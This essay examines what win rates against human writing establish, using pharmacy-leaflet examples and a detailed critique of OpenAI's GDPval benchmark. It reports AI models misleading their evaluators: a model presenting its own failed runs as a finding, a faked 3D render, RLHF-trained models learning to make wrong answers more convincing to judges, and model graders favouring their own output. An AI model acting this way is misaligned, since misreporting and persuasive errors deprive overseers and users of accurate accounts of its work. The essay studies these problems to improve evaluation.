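When models surpass people, evaluators can replace the human text with a strong model's text, as GDPval suggests. Win rates then move back towards the middle, and a few dozen judgements can again rank models. However, 50 per cent now means parity with the new baseline model.

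Any claim about how later models compare with people then depends on chaining win rates. If the new baseline beat human texts 95 per cent of the time and a later model beats that baseline 70 per cent of the time, the later model's predicted win rate over people is 97.8 per cent, but nobody has observed that rate. The later model may have beaten the baseline because it was more polished, while readers comparing it with a person might find it bland. The original 95 per cent also becomes more dated with each new baseline, because it still rests on the same human texts, writers and judges.

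Another option is to make the human side stronger, with better writers, more time or the best of several texts. If the Bradley–Terry model extends to choices among many texts, a model whose odds against one human text are *o* beats the best of *k* such texts with probability

*o* / (*o* + *k*)

With *o* = 1, this is 1 / (*k* + 1), the score of an equally good model. The models that won 95 and 99 per cent of the time would win 66 and 91 per cent against the best of ten human texts, so the gap between them grows from 4 percentage points to 25.

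The extension to many texts is only approximate. When Bakshi and colleagues had model judges choose among three answers, a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from that answer. If human texts resemble each other more than they resemble the model's, they will split the votes for human writing, and the model will do better than the formula predicts. Collecting ten human texts per prompt is also expensive.

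A compromise that takes less work is to rank the models against each other and keep a small set of human texts that every new model is also compared with. In the freelance projects, the agents succeeded against people on only about 2 to 6 of the 240 projects, too few to rank them, so the researchers ranked the agents by comparing them with each other and used the direct test against people to set the human level. If a model is predicted to win 97.8 per cent of the time, 100 comparisons with human texts are too few to confirm that exact figure, but they would reveal a drop to 80 per cent.

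## What a preference over human text does and does not establish

A well-run preference study shows only how often its judges, when asked a specific question, chose the model's text over text by the study's human writers on the prompts used. It does not establish that the model writes well or that what it writes is true, although people often take it to show such things.

Suppose a model and a team of three pharmacists each write a leaflet for each of 100 medicines. Five patients read each pair without knowing who wrote which, and choose the leaflet they would rather receive. They choose the model's leaflet in 300 of the 500 comparisons, or 60 per cent. That is decent evidence of what patients like these would choose. But the leaflets may still not be good enough to hand out, and some of the doses may be wrong.

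### Better than the other text, but good enough?

If the pharmacists wrote in a hurry, patients might struggle with every leaflet and still choose the model's 60 per cent of the time because it was slightly less confusing. The figure could be the same if the pharmacists and the model both wrote very well. To find out whether a leaflet is good enough, evaluators need a standard that doesn't depend on the text it is compared with.

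Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied such a standard in autumn 2026, when it graded AI models on work that its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

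Epoch scored each model's work by the percentage of Epoch's requirements for an employee that it met. A score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Epoch would have rejected or asked for revisions to all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

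In November, Epoch published results for newer models in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 per cent, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The two leading models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index did not reflect the 17-point gap between them.

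A model can meet an average of 82 per cent of the requirements and still pass no task. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an 82 per cent chance of meeting each one independently, it meets all 20 only about 2 per cent of the time (0.82²⁰). Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65 per cent also does not mean that a model is 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, because it may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

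Models can fail Epoch's standard and still have high win rates elsewhere. If a model's draft meets 16 of a report's 20 requirements and a contractor's draft meets 13, an editor who goes by those requirements will prefer the model's draft and publish neither. If this happened with every report, the model would have a win rate of 100 per cent and an acceptance rate of zero.

The tasks and the people the models are compared with also differ. Most preference studies use short texts, while Epoch's tasks include whole pieces of research, where one early mistake can spoil everything after it. A Reddit user who spends a few minutes writing is also easier to beat than a professional. When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic, it included too much information, while an Epoch designer produced a simple chart. The model would probably have lost that comparison under either method.

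Epoch's standard is only one organisation's idea of good work, and 11 tasks are a small sample. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so the same work could pass or fail depending on whose standard applied. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, so the finding that no task passed partly reflects which tasks were left. Employees' first drafts sometimes need revision too. To compare the models with people, Epoch's staff would have to attempt the same tasks once, under the same conditions and with the same grading.

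### An even 50 per cent and an uneven one

Two models can have the same win rate and be useful in very different ways:

| | Leaflets for tablets (half the prompts) | Leaflets for inhalers (the other half) | Overall win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A pharmacy chain could have model A write about tablets and pharmacists write about inhalers. Patients would then get the version they prefer 90 per cent of the time. Dividing the work this way would gain nothing with model B.

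Both models win about half the time, so evaluators who collect one judgement per prompt can't tell them apart from the total alone. They can do so by splitting the results by type of medicine, if they think of that division. Otherwise they need at least two judgements of each pair. If each judge independently has a 90 per cent chance of preferring model A's version of a tablet leaflet and a 10 per cent chance of preferring its version of an inhaler leaflet, two judges of the same pair will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). For model B, they will agree only 50 per cent of the time.

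The best models are still often uneven in this way. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick describes Claude Fable 5.2 as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He says these gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer come from simple errors or invented facts. This is one experienced user's impression, but it fits Epoch's October results, in which the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results.

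Evaluators could therefore unintentionally raise or lower a model's win rate by choosing prompts that are easy to collect. A set of mostly short, well-specified requests would hide the tasks the model does worst.

### A wrong dose counts as one loss

In a pairwise comparison, a clumsy sentence and a wrong dose each count as at most one loss for the model, although their consequences for a patient are very different. Suppose a confusing sentence leads to a phone call that costs the pharmacy £5, and a wrong dose costs £20,000 on average in treatment and compensation.

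| Per 1,000 leaflets | Pharmacists | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a confusing sentence | 200 | 50 |
| Cost at £5 each | £1,000 | £250 |
| With a wrong dose | 1 | 4 |
| Cost at £20,000 each | £20,000 | £80,000 |
| Total cost | £21,000 | £80,250 |

Patients might well prefer the model's leaflets, which are confusing only a quarter as often, but the model's mistakes cost nearly four times as much. The model saves £750 on phone calls but makes three more dosing errors, so it is cheaper only if each wrong dose costs less than £250.

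The difference would barely affect the win rate. Even if patients noticed all four wrong doses and rejected those leaflets, the model would lose at most 0.4 percentage points. If 4 leaflets in 1,000 have a wrong dose, a sample of 100 would include none of them about 67 per cent of the time (0.996¹⁰⁰). To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 leaflet in 1,000 has a wrong dose, evaluators would have to check about 3,000 leaflets and find no wrong doses.

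An evaluation can stop good style from making up for a serious fault by setting requirements that every text must meet. Upwork did this when it tested three AI models on 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*. Expert freelancers wrote between 5 and 20 criteria for each job and labelled each one critical, important, optional or pitfall. A job counted as complete only if the work met every critical and important criterion.

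It also helps to record why a text lost. Scale AI sorted the AI agents' failed submissions in the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test that used real freelance projects, by type of failure. It found that 45.6 per cent of them fell below a professional standard and 35.7 per cent included incomplete or malformed files, such as videos that stopped early. A win rate would count each of these failures simply as a loss, even though a client might be able to use an amateurish video but not an empty folder.

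### Readers can prefer a wrong answer

Since patients usually can't check the doses, they may go by how sure the writer sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied this with models that are now obsolete. One group of crowd workers scored texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and another marked specific errors in the same texts. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of what was in the request.

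In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. They carefully checked a sample of the texts and compared their findings with the crowd workers'. The workers missed some factual errors, and missed more when the text was assertive. Assertive texts also got higher marks for quality, with a correlation of 0.68, though the researchers acknowledge that good answers may come across as more assertive.

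Asking a separate question about accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, the researchers included answers that the same models had written for different prompts. These answers were irrelevant but no less accurate than usual. Workers still marked them as less factual, probably because a bad first impression affected their other ratings.

Those experiments used ratings of single texts. For a comparison with human writing, Hosking and colleagues cite Kabir and colleagues' 2023 study of programming questions, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answer to a human one 39 per cent of the time, although 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. All the preferred ChatGPT answers could have come from the 48 per cent without errors, so these two figures don't prove that people preferred wrong answers. To find out whether they did, evaluators have to record preference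 and correctness for the same pair.

Here is how that might look for the leaflets, if an outside pharmacist checked all 200 of them for factual errors of any kind:

| Errors in the pair | Comparisons | Model preferred | Model's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither leaflet | 400 | 220 | 55% |
| Only the model's leaflet | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| Only the pharmacists' leaflet | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Both leaflets | 10 | 8 | 80% |
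| All | 500 | 300 | 60% |

In 48 comparisons (45 in the second row and 3 in the third), a patient chose a leaflet with an error over one without. If the evaluators decide that an accurate leaflet always beats an inaccurate one, the model wins none of the 60 comparisons in the second row and all 30 in the third. Its total is then 220 + 30 + 8 = 258 of 500, or 51.6 per cent, so nearly all of its original lead came from patients who couldn't see the mistakes.

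More recent models still produce work that looks better than it is. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a fake 3D render by GPT-5.5 that a reviewer could catch only by opening the project and inspecting the geometry. Similarly, a reader of GPT-6 Astra's finished report in Epoch's test would have had to look at the failed runs to know that its "finding" was wrong. These are single cases, so they don't show how often a current model would win a comparison by producing work like this.

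### How training on preferences weakens the test

Developers commonly use a reward model to train language models on people's preferences, as OpenAI did in 2020 for summaries of Reddit posts. This training encourages accuracy if people reward it, but if they also reward confident mistakes, the model can learn to make its mistakes more convincing, which will appear as an improvement in a later preference test.

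Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on tasks with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for this kind of training. In the reading task, a small language model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it, and judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, judges had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it. The judges assessed outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

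| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, votes on Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

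Judges approved of the trained models' work more often, though it was hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, judges were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because judges used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones.

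Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself or offered irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programs it wrote became harder to read, so judges relied on their own simple tests. One faulty program passed every test the judges wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full test set. The untrained model's version passed 58.3 per cent of the full set, but judges recognised it as faulty more easily.

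Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correctness instead of approval. Correctness then improved, and the models' remaining errors misled judges far less often. So the models were able to improve, and the flawed reward was at least part of the reason they had not.

The experiment used models with 7 billion parameters, which were small even in 2024, and judges assessed one output at a time instead of comparing it with human work. The programming reward imitated the judges' habits by checking whether a program passed two simple tests, and wasn't learned from preferences. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's models. The mechanism still applies, and a pairwise example can make it clearer.

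Take only the pairs in which one answer is right and the other is wrong, and suppose that the model and the human writer are wrong equally often. Judges who spot the error choose the right answer. Judges who miss it go by polish, and choose the model's answer 80 per cent of the time. If judges spot 40 per cent of errors, the model's win rate is

- 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 per cent when the model is wrong
- 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 88 per cent when the human writer is wrong

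and 68 per cent overall. Now suppose that training makes the model's errors harder to see, so that judges spot only 10 per cent of them. The model then wins 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, of the pairs in which it is wrong. Its overall win rate rises to 80 per cent, although it is no more accurate than before.

More judgements would only measure the 80 per cent more precisely. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a similar problem with benchmarks as an equation:

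score = true quality + systematic bias + noise / validity of the benchmark

Averaging a preference test over many judges reduces the noise but not the bias, because most judges miss the same errors. Training on preferences can make the bias larger.

Recruiting new judges doesn't necessarily help either. In the second row of Wen and colleagues' results, the reward came from visitors to Chatbot Arena and the judges came from Upwork, yet the judges still accepted far more wrong answers after the model was trained. New judges protect against a model that has learned the particular tastes of the people who trained it, but not against weaknesses that most readers share.

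### Do experts, sources, time or AI assistance help?

Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained judges with an incentive to be accurate. Wen and colleagues used programmers experienced in Python, and they paid readers $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, but training the model still made both groups less accurate. Greater expertise might have helped more, but the study didn't compare stronger and weaker judges. Esposito and Zhang argue that few experts can test the best models, and that as models improve, the cost of tests hard enough to tell them apart rises faster and faster.

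Judges in the reading task also had the source, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, and nobody can read that much carefully in three minutes. Judges' access to the source can even help a model that quotes selectively, because a judge who looks up the quotation will find it there and may stop checking.

Giving readers more time seems the most promising solution. The answer key for the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful readers can settle questions like these. Unlimited time is expensive when a study needs hundreds of comparisons, but evaluators can collect every reader's preference and pay experts to check a random sample of the texts thoroughly. The experts' checks would give an estimate of the error rate in the human texts and in the generated ones.

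AI assistance is useful when it produces something that a person can verify. An AI system could list the factual claims in a leaflet beside the relevant lines of the official guidance, or write harder tests for a program. Wen and colleagues note that researchers had rarely tried such assistance on subtle, misleading errors. Wen and colleagues tested a different aid, a detector based on a model's internal activity. Such detectors had been nearly perfect at recognising flaws that researchers had deliberately trained a model to write, but this one did little better than guessing on errors that arose from ordinary training.

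Letting an AI system choose the better text is riskier than asking people to choose. In Epoch's November study, models preferred their own output to better human work. The Center for AI Safety points out that a model judge that can't reliably operate 3D software won't open the project file and discover that a render is fake.

### When the reader's choice is close to the thing measured

Readers can't be wrong about which of two stories they enjoy more. For taste, style and much of what makes a text useful, a reader's choice is close to what evaluators want to know. It is often closer than a list of requirements, since a comic short story can meet every requirement without making anyone laugh.

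A list of requirements also depends on the preferences of the person who wrote it. Readers can react to faults that nobody thought to list, such as an overcrowded chart. They also notice objective faults. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, six of the ten types of error lowered the overall score, and the other four were too rare to have much effect.

Training on preferences is less of a problem here as well. If a model learns from readers' choices to write stories they enjoy more, it has improved at the task. But a choice between two short texts shows only what readers like at that moment. They may prefer a vivid opening but tire of the same style over 300 pages. They may also like one story by a model but be bored by the tenth that resembles it, which comparisons of single stories would not reveal.

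Readers' preferences reveal less about a text's usefulness than about their taste, but more than about its truth. Patients comparing two inhaler leaflets can say which looks more helpful, and they are probably right about the print size or the order of the instructions. But a patient who finds a leaflet clear may still use the inhaler wrongly. To test this, evaluators can give each patient a practice inhaler and one of the two leaflets at random, then count how many in each group use the inhaler correctly. Hosking and colleagues likewise suggest measuring how useful a model is under real conditions.

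### What each claim needs

| Claim about the leaflets | What to measure besides the win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Patients like these prefer the model's leaflets to these pharmacists' | Nothing more, if the study is sound |
| The model's leaflets are good enough to hand out | The share that meet a standard fixed in advance, with the pharmacists' leaflets graded in the same way |
| The model is much better, not just slightly better | The strength of each preference |
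| The model does well on every kind of medicine | A separate win rate for each kind, and at least two judgements per pair |
| The leaflets are safe to use without checking | The number of severe errors in a sample of thousands, and what each would cost |
| The leaflets are accurate | An expert check against the official guidance, with enough time and no knowledge of who wrote what |
| Patients understand the leaflets better | How many patients use the medicine correctly after reading one |
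| A new version of the model is better, not just more persuasive | Accuracy and correct use for both versions, measured in the same way |
| Readers will go on liking the model's writing | The choices of people who have read many of its texts over weeks or months |

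## Checking a published claim: GDPval and its industry experts

When OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 was the best of the seven models tested. It matched or beat experienced professionals in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues first described this as "just over half the tasks", then corrected it to "just under half". The corrected wording still makes the model look better than it was, because it counts every tie as a success. Claude lost the other 52.4 per cent of comparisons, so it lost more often than it won.

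Later models have scored far higher. In December 2025, OpenAI called GPT-5.2 its first model to perform "at or above a human expert level", based on a score of 70.9 per cent. How much of that claim holds depends on the human work used for comparison, who the graders were and how their judgements were counted.

### The professionals and their advantages

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, editors and hotel concierges. OpenAI chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP, and within them the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, such as a finished document, spreadsheet or slide deck. In one task, a concierge at a Hawaiian golf club has to turn written instructions and screenshots into an illustrated guide to handling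 reservations.

Human graders compared the models' work with that of professionals on 220 of these tasks, five from each occupation. OpenAI has published the requests and reference files for this set.

The human baseline is strong. Patwardhan and colleagues required the professionals to have at least four years' experience, and they averaged 14. About one in ten applicants passed the screening, and the pay was at least $40 an hour. The 220 tasks took an average of 404 minutes each, according to the professionals' own estimates, which reviewers checked.

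The professionals also had an advantage over the models because each of them wrote both the request and the deliverable, based on their own work, and so knew what the request was for. Reviewers then commented on each task about five times on average, and the professionals revised it between reviews. If they revised the deliverables too, the models' output was compared with something closer to a final draft than a first attempt.

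Parity with these deliverables is therefore a stricter standard than parity with another professional who receives the same request. Suppose OpenAI hired a second lawyer for each legal task, and the second lawyers scored 42 per cent against the lawyers who set the tasks, counting each tie as half a win. A model that also scored 42 per cent would match a competent colleague but fall 8 points short of parity with the task writers. Even a few dozen second deliverables would give a rough estimate of the task writers' advantage.

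### What the graders saw

Other professionals from the same occupation graded the deliverables. They received the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained their choices. Each comparison took over an hour on average, which makes this one of the more careful preference studies. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, judges had three minutes to check a long passage, so they had far less chance of catching a mistake.

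Agreement between two graders of the same deliverable was 70.8 per cent, using an unusual formula that gives full credit for the same verdict, half credit when only one grader calls a tie, and none for opposite verdicts. A grader who called every pair a tie would therefore score at least 50 per cent.

The 70.8 per cent is also an average over models of very different quality. GPT-4o's listed win rate was only 12.5 per cent. Ignoring ties, two graders who each preferred its work that often would agree on 78 per cent of pairs by chance alone. Patwardhan and colleagues confirm that agreement was highest for the weaker models, so it must have been below 71 per cent for some of the stronger ones, which are the models to which a claim of parity would apply.

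The GDPval paper reports that blinding was imperfect. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content alone, because editing would have changed the work under test. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. Graders could also rank more than two deliverables at once, which may have made the human one easier to pick out. It is hard to tell whether the imperfect blinding favoured the models or the human experts.

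Layout had a measurable effect on the results. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. In a new prompt, Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to convert its pages to images, inspect them, check its work and avoid padding. The squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 per cent, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 points. Clients care about black squares, so it is fair to count this gain, but it shows that a score can move by 5 points without any change to the model.

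The researchers also tried having GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts. If it always chose correctly, a model only as good as the professionals would beat a single human deliverable 80 per cent of the time.

Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets, slides and every other format except plain text, where GPT-5 led but win rates were low. The plain-text tasks also came from a different mix of occupations, so the format may not explain the difference. Still, Claude's 47.6 per cent is mainly a result about finished office files, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a measure of how well Claude writes.

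### Why the parity line is in the wrong place

Scores had risen a long way by the 2026 ICLR conference. Patwardhan and colleagues reported on their poster that several models were above "the 50% parity line" and that the best had reached roughly 74 per cent, counting wins and ties. The best model was probably GPT-5.2 Pro, for which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* lists 74.1 per cent.

When ties count as wins, a model that wins as often as it loses scores (1 + *t*)/2, where *t* is the tie rate, rather than 50 per cent. If 12 per cent of comparisons are ties, parity is 56 per cent, and a model scoring 53 per cent would appear to be ahead of the professionals despite losing to them more often than it won.

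The correct baseline depends on the tie rate, which is hard to work out. Patwardhan and colleagues list a "win rate" of 39.0 per cent for GPT-5 and define it as how often graders rated the model's work better. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* gives GPT-5 38.8 per cent for wins and ties combined. Wins alone can't exceed wins plus ties on the same data, so the 39.0 per cent probably includes ties too.

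The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning and computer use* describes a chart with a dashed line for human experts at 50 per cent. The article splits GPT-5.4's score of 83.0 per cent into 70.8 per cent wins and 69.2 per cent ties, which is impossible. Both numbers may be shares of wins, the first for GPT-5.4 and the second for GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 82.0 per cent in total. Their tie rates would then be 12.2 and 12.8 per cent. Such similar rates make this explanation plausible but don't confirm it.

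Whether the highest scores reach parity doesn't depend on the exact tie rate. A model that wins or ties a share *S* of its comparisons is at or above parity as long as the tie rate is no higher than 2*S* − 1. The table applies this limit to the published scores, then shows the scores with ties split evenly, assuming 12 per cent of comparisons are ties.

| Model | Wins or ties | Above parity if ties are below | Score with 12% ties split |
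| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | Never | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | Never | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 34.6% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 41.8% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 48.2% | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 60.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 66.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 69.8% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 would be behind the professionals only if graders had called ties in more than two out of five comparisons. That seems unlikely, since they spent an hour on each one, so the misplaced 50 per cent baseline probably doesn't change the conclusion about GPT-5.2 or the stronger models. It would matter for a model that scored between 50 and 60 per cent.

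The scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026), which doesn't identify the graders. GPT-5.2's 70.9 per cent is the most recent of these results that OpenAI explicitly says human experts judged, so it is safer to cite for a claim about what professionals prefer.

OpenAI could supply the missing tie rate by printing both the win rate and the wins-plus-ties score in its announcements. Subtracting the first from the second gives the tie rate. According to Epoch AI, the public GDPval leaderboard gives both numbers, and Epoch uses the win rate in its own default chart.

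### How much information 1,980 gradings contain

Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt. That makes nine gradings per task and 1,980 per model.

The nine gradings of each task are not independent, because they all concern the same request and the same human deliverable. Treating them as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of 45.4 to 49.8 per cent around Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6 per cent. If the correlation between two gradings of a task is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4, so the 1,980 gradings carry as much information as about 582 independent ones. The interval then runs from 43.5 to 51.7 per cent.

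This wider interval includes 50 per cent, which would be parity if there were no ties. If 12 per cent of comparisons were ties, counting each tie as half a win gives Claude a score of 41.6 per cent, with an interval from about 38 to 45, so the professionals have a clear lead. Unless ties were very rare, it is safe to conclude that the professionals were ahead.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. The actual correlation should be higher between two graders of the same attempt than between graders of different attempts. An analyst with the raw gradings could avoid the assumption by resampling whole tasks.

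More graders per task would have helped little, because at this correlation 220 tasks can never be equivalent to more than 220 / 0.3, or about 733, independent gradings. Spreading the same 1,980 gradings over 660 tasks, with three each, would have been equivalent to about 1,240. OpenAI had 1,320 tasks to choose from, but each extra task would also have needed model outputs and graders who knew the occupation.

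Win rates quickly lose precision when the results are broken down. Patwardhan and colleagues chart them for each of the 44 occupations, each based on five tasks and 45 gradings per model. Assuming the same correlation, those 45 gradings are worth about 13 independent ones, so a 50 per cent score has an interval of roughly 27 points either way. That is too imprecise to conclude that AI has overtaken editors but not pharmacists. The sector win rates, based on about 25 tasks each, are a little more precise, at roughly 12 points either way.

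Small gains between models are also uncertain. GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4. If OpenAI used the same design for both, that gap is less than one standard error, assuming the two sets of gradings were independent.

The overall average also gives every occupation equal weight, because each contributes five tasks, so concierges count as much as software developers. Despite the benchmark's name, 47.6 per cent isn't a share of GDP or of the wages people earn for this work.

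### How bad were the losses?

Patwardhan and colleagues went further than most by measuring how badly GPT-5 lost. They had other experts rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version. About 3 per cent of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or advised fraud. Another 26 per cent or so were "bad", or unfit for use. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". In 23 per cent of cases, the second expert thought the model's version was better.

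GPT-5 lost about 61 per cent of its comparisons, so the catastrophic losses come to nearly 2 per cent of all its deliverables, and the bad and catastrophic losses together to about 18 per cent. The second experts rated only the deliverables that lost, so the true figures could be higher, because a deliverable can win on presentation and still contain a dangerous error. It would also be wrong to add 14 points to GPT-5's score for the losses these experts would have reversed, because they might have reversed some of its wins as well.

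Professionals also make dangerous mistakes, but these ratings don't cover human work, so they don't show whether professionals make such mistakes in 2 per cent of deliverables or in 0.2 per cent. To find out, the same experts would have to rate a sample of the human work without knowing whose it was.

The severity ratings also affect what the win rate means for an employer. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time saved if a professional lets GPT-5 try a task, reviews the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes for a task that took a person 404, so it was 90 times as fast. But the review takes 109 minutes, and the researchers assume that the professional redoes the whole task whenever the model would have lost the comparison:

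4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times as fast as doing the task alone. The assumption treats every losing deliverable as unusable, but the experts rated about 71 per cent of them acceptable or better. If the professional redid only the bad and catastrophic ones, the total would fall to about 185 minutes, which is 2.2 times as fast as working alone. The same win rate is compatible with both figures. Neither includes the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses, which the researchers acknowledge could be very large in some fields.

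### When the request leaves things out

Graders rated 89 per cent of the prompts in GDPval's open set as well specified, and real managers rarely give such complete instructions. To see how much this detail helped, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out details such as where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result.

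GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts and struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the 220 tasks, so its win rates aren't comparable with the main results.

It also provides little evidence on whether people cope with vague requests better than models do. The people who produced the human deliverables had written the full requests themselves, so they never had to guess. A fair test would give the short version to a different professional and let both that person and the model ask questions, as an employee would. Professionals would probably do better, since much of their experience is in working out what clients mean, but GDPval hasn't tested this.

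### Replacing the graders with a model

Patwardhan and colleagues put the cost of a professional's first review of a task at $86, so 1,980 gradings would cost around $170,000 per model if each took as long as a first review. Because of this cost, they built an automated grader from GPT-5. It reads the request, the reference files, the two deliverables and a list of criteria, then picks the better deliverable.

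The automated grader agrees with human graders 65.7 per cent of the time, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as within 5 per cent of the agreement between two humans. The gap looks larger when chance is taken into account, because two graders who ignored the work would still agree at least 50 per cent of the time under this formula. Human graders agreed with each other 20.8 points above that 50 per cent baseline, and the automated grader agreed with them 15.7 points above it, so its agreement beyond chance was at most about three quarters of the human figure.

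The automated grader also tracked human judgement less well on work by capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output. A developer that used it to measure progress would therefore be relying on it where it is weakest. It has no internet access, runs only Python code and handles sound poorly, so the researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks. They still recommend human experts and do not consider the grader a full substitute.

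Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs a version called GDPval-AA, which uses a model judge and places the results on an Elo scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) uses scores from GDPval-AA's second version in its table of professional tasks instead of the earlier percentages. Claude Fable 5 has 1,759.6 points and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's top model at the time, has 1,747.8. All eight entries are models, so the table can't show where the professionals would rank.

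The professionals' position on GDPval-AA also cannot be reliably estimated from the older GDPval results. GPT-5.5 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 531 points on GDPval-AA, which implies it would win about 96 per cent of direct comparisons. The two models' scores against professionals on GDPval imply only about 70 per cent, if 12 per cent of comparisons were ties. The judges, the tools and perhaps the exact model versions differed between the tests, so the use of a model as judge may not explain the gap.

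OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 included no GDPval score, according to EconoTimes (2026), so the best-known percentages describe models several generations old. Newer models would probably score higher under the same conditions, although developers have had the 220 requests for over a year and could have used them to prepare their models.

### Criticism and OpenAI's answers

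In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing occupations by their share of GDP is a mistake. They point out that AI's effects are uneven and that many ordinary tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology. Because they created a rival test, they have a reason to find fault with GDPval.

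Patwardhan and colleagues had already explained that they wanted broad coverage of paid work, including areas where few people use AI yet, so that they could assess AI's economic relevance before it showed up in adoption statistics. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. A government planning for changes in office work needs results for concierges and clerks, which someone following the most advanced uses of AI can do without.

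The researchers also concede many of the other objections. GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or conversations with other people, and each task is a single exchange. The researchers call the dataset a limited first version, and their ethics statement warns that people could misuse the results to make premature claims about job replacement. These concessions are hard to reconcile with the later product announcement, whose phrase "human expert level" covers far more than GDPval tests.

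OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) associates larger gains on GDPval with faster growth in businesses' use of the company's most advanced models. The correlation was 0.34 across 19 types of department, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports, and OpenAI's researchers accept that benchmarks don't capture everything that affects usage. With so few departments, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no link. People also adopt tools for reasons other than quality, such as price and advertising. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that GDPval measures something useful at work, and it has no bearing on whether the models have reached the human level.

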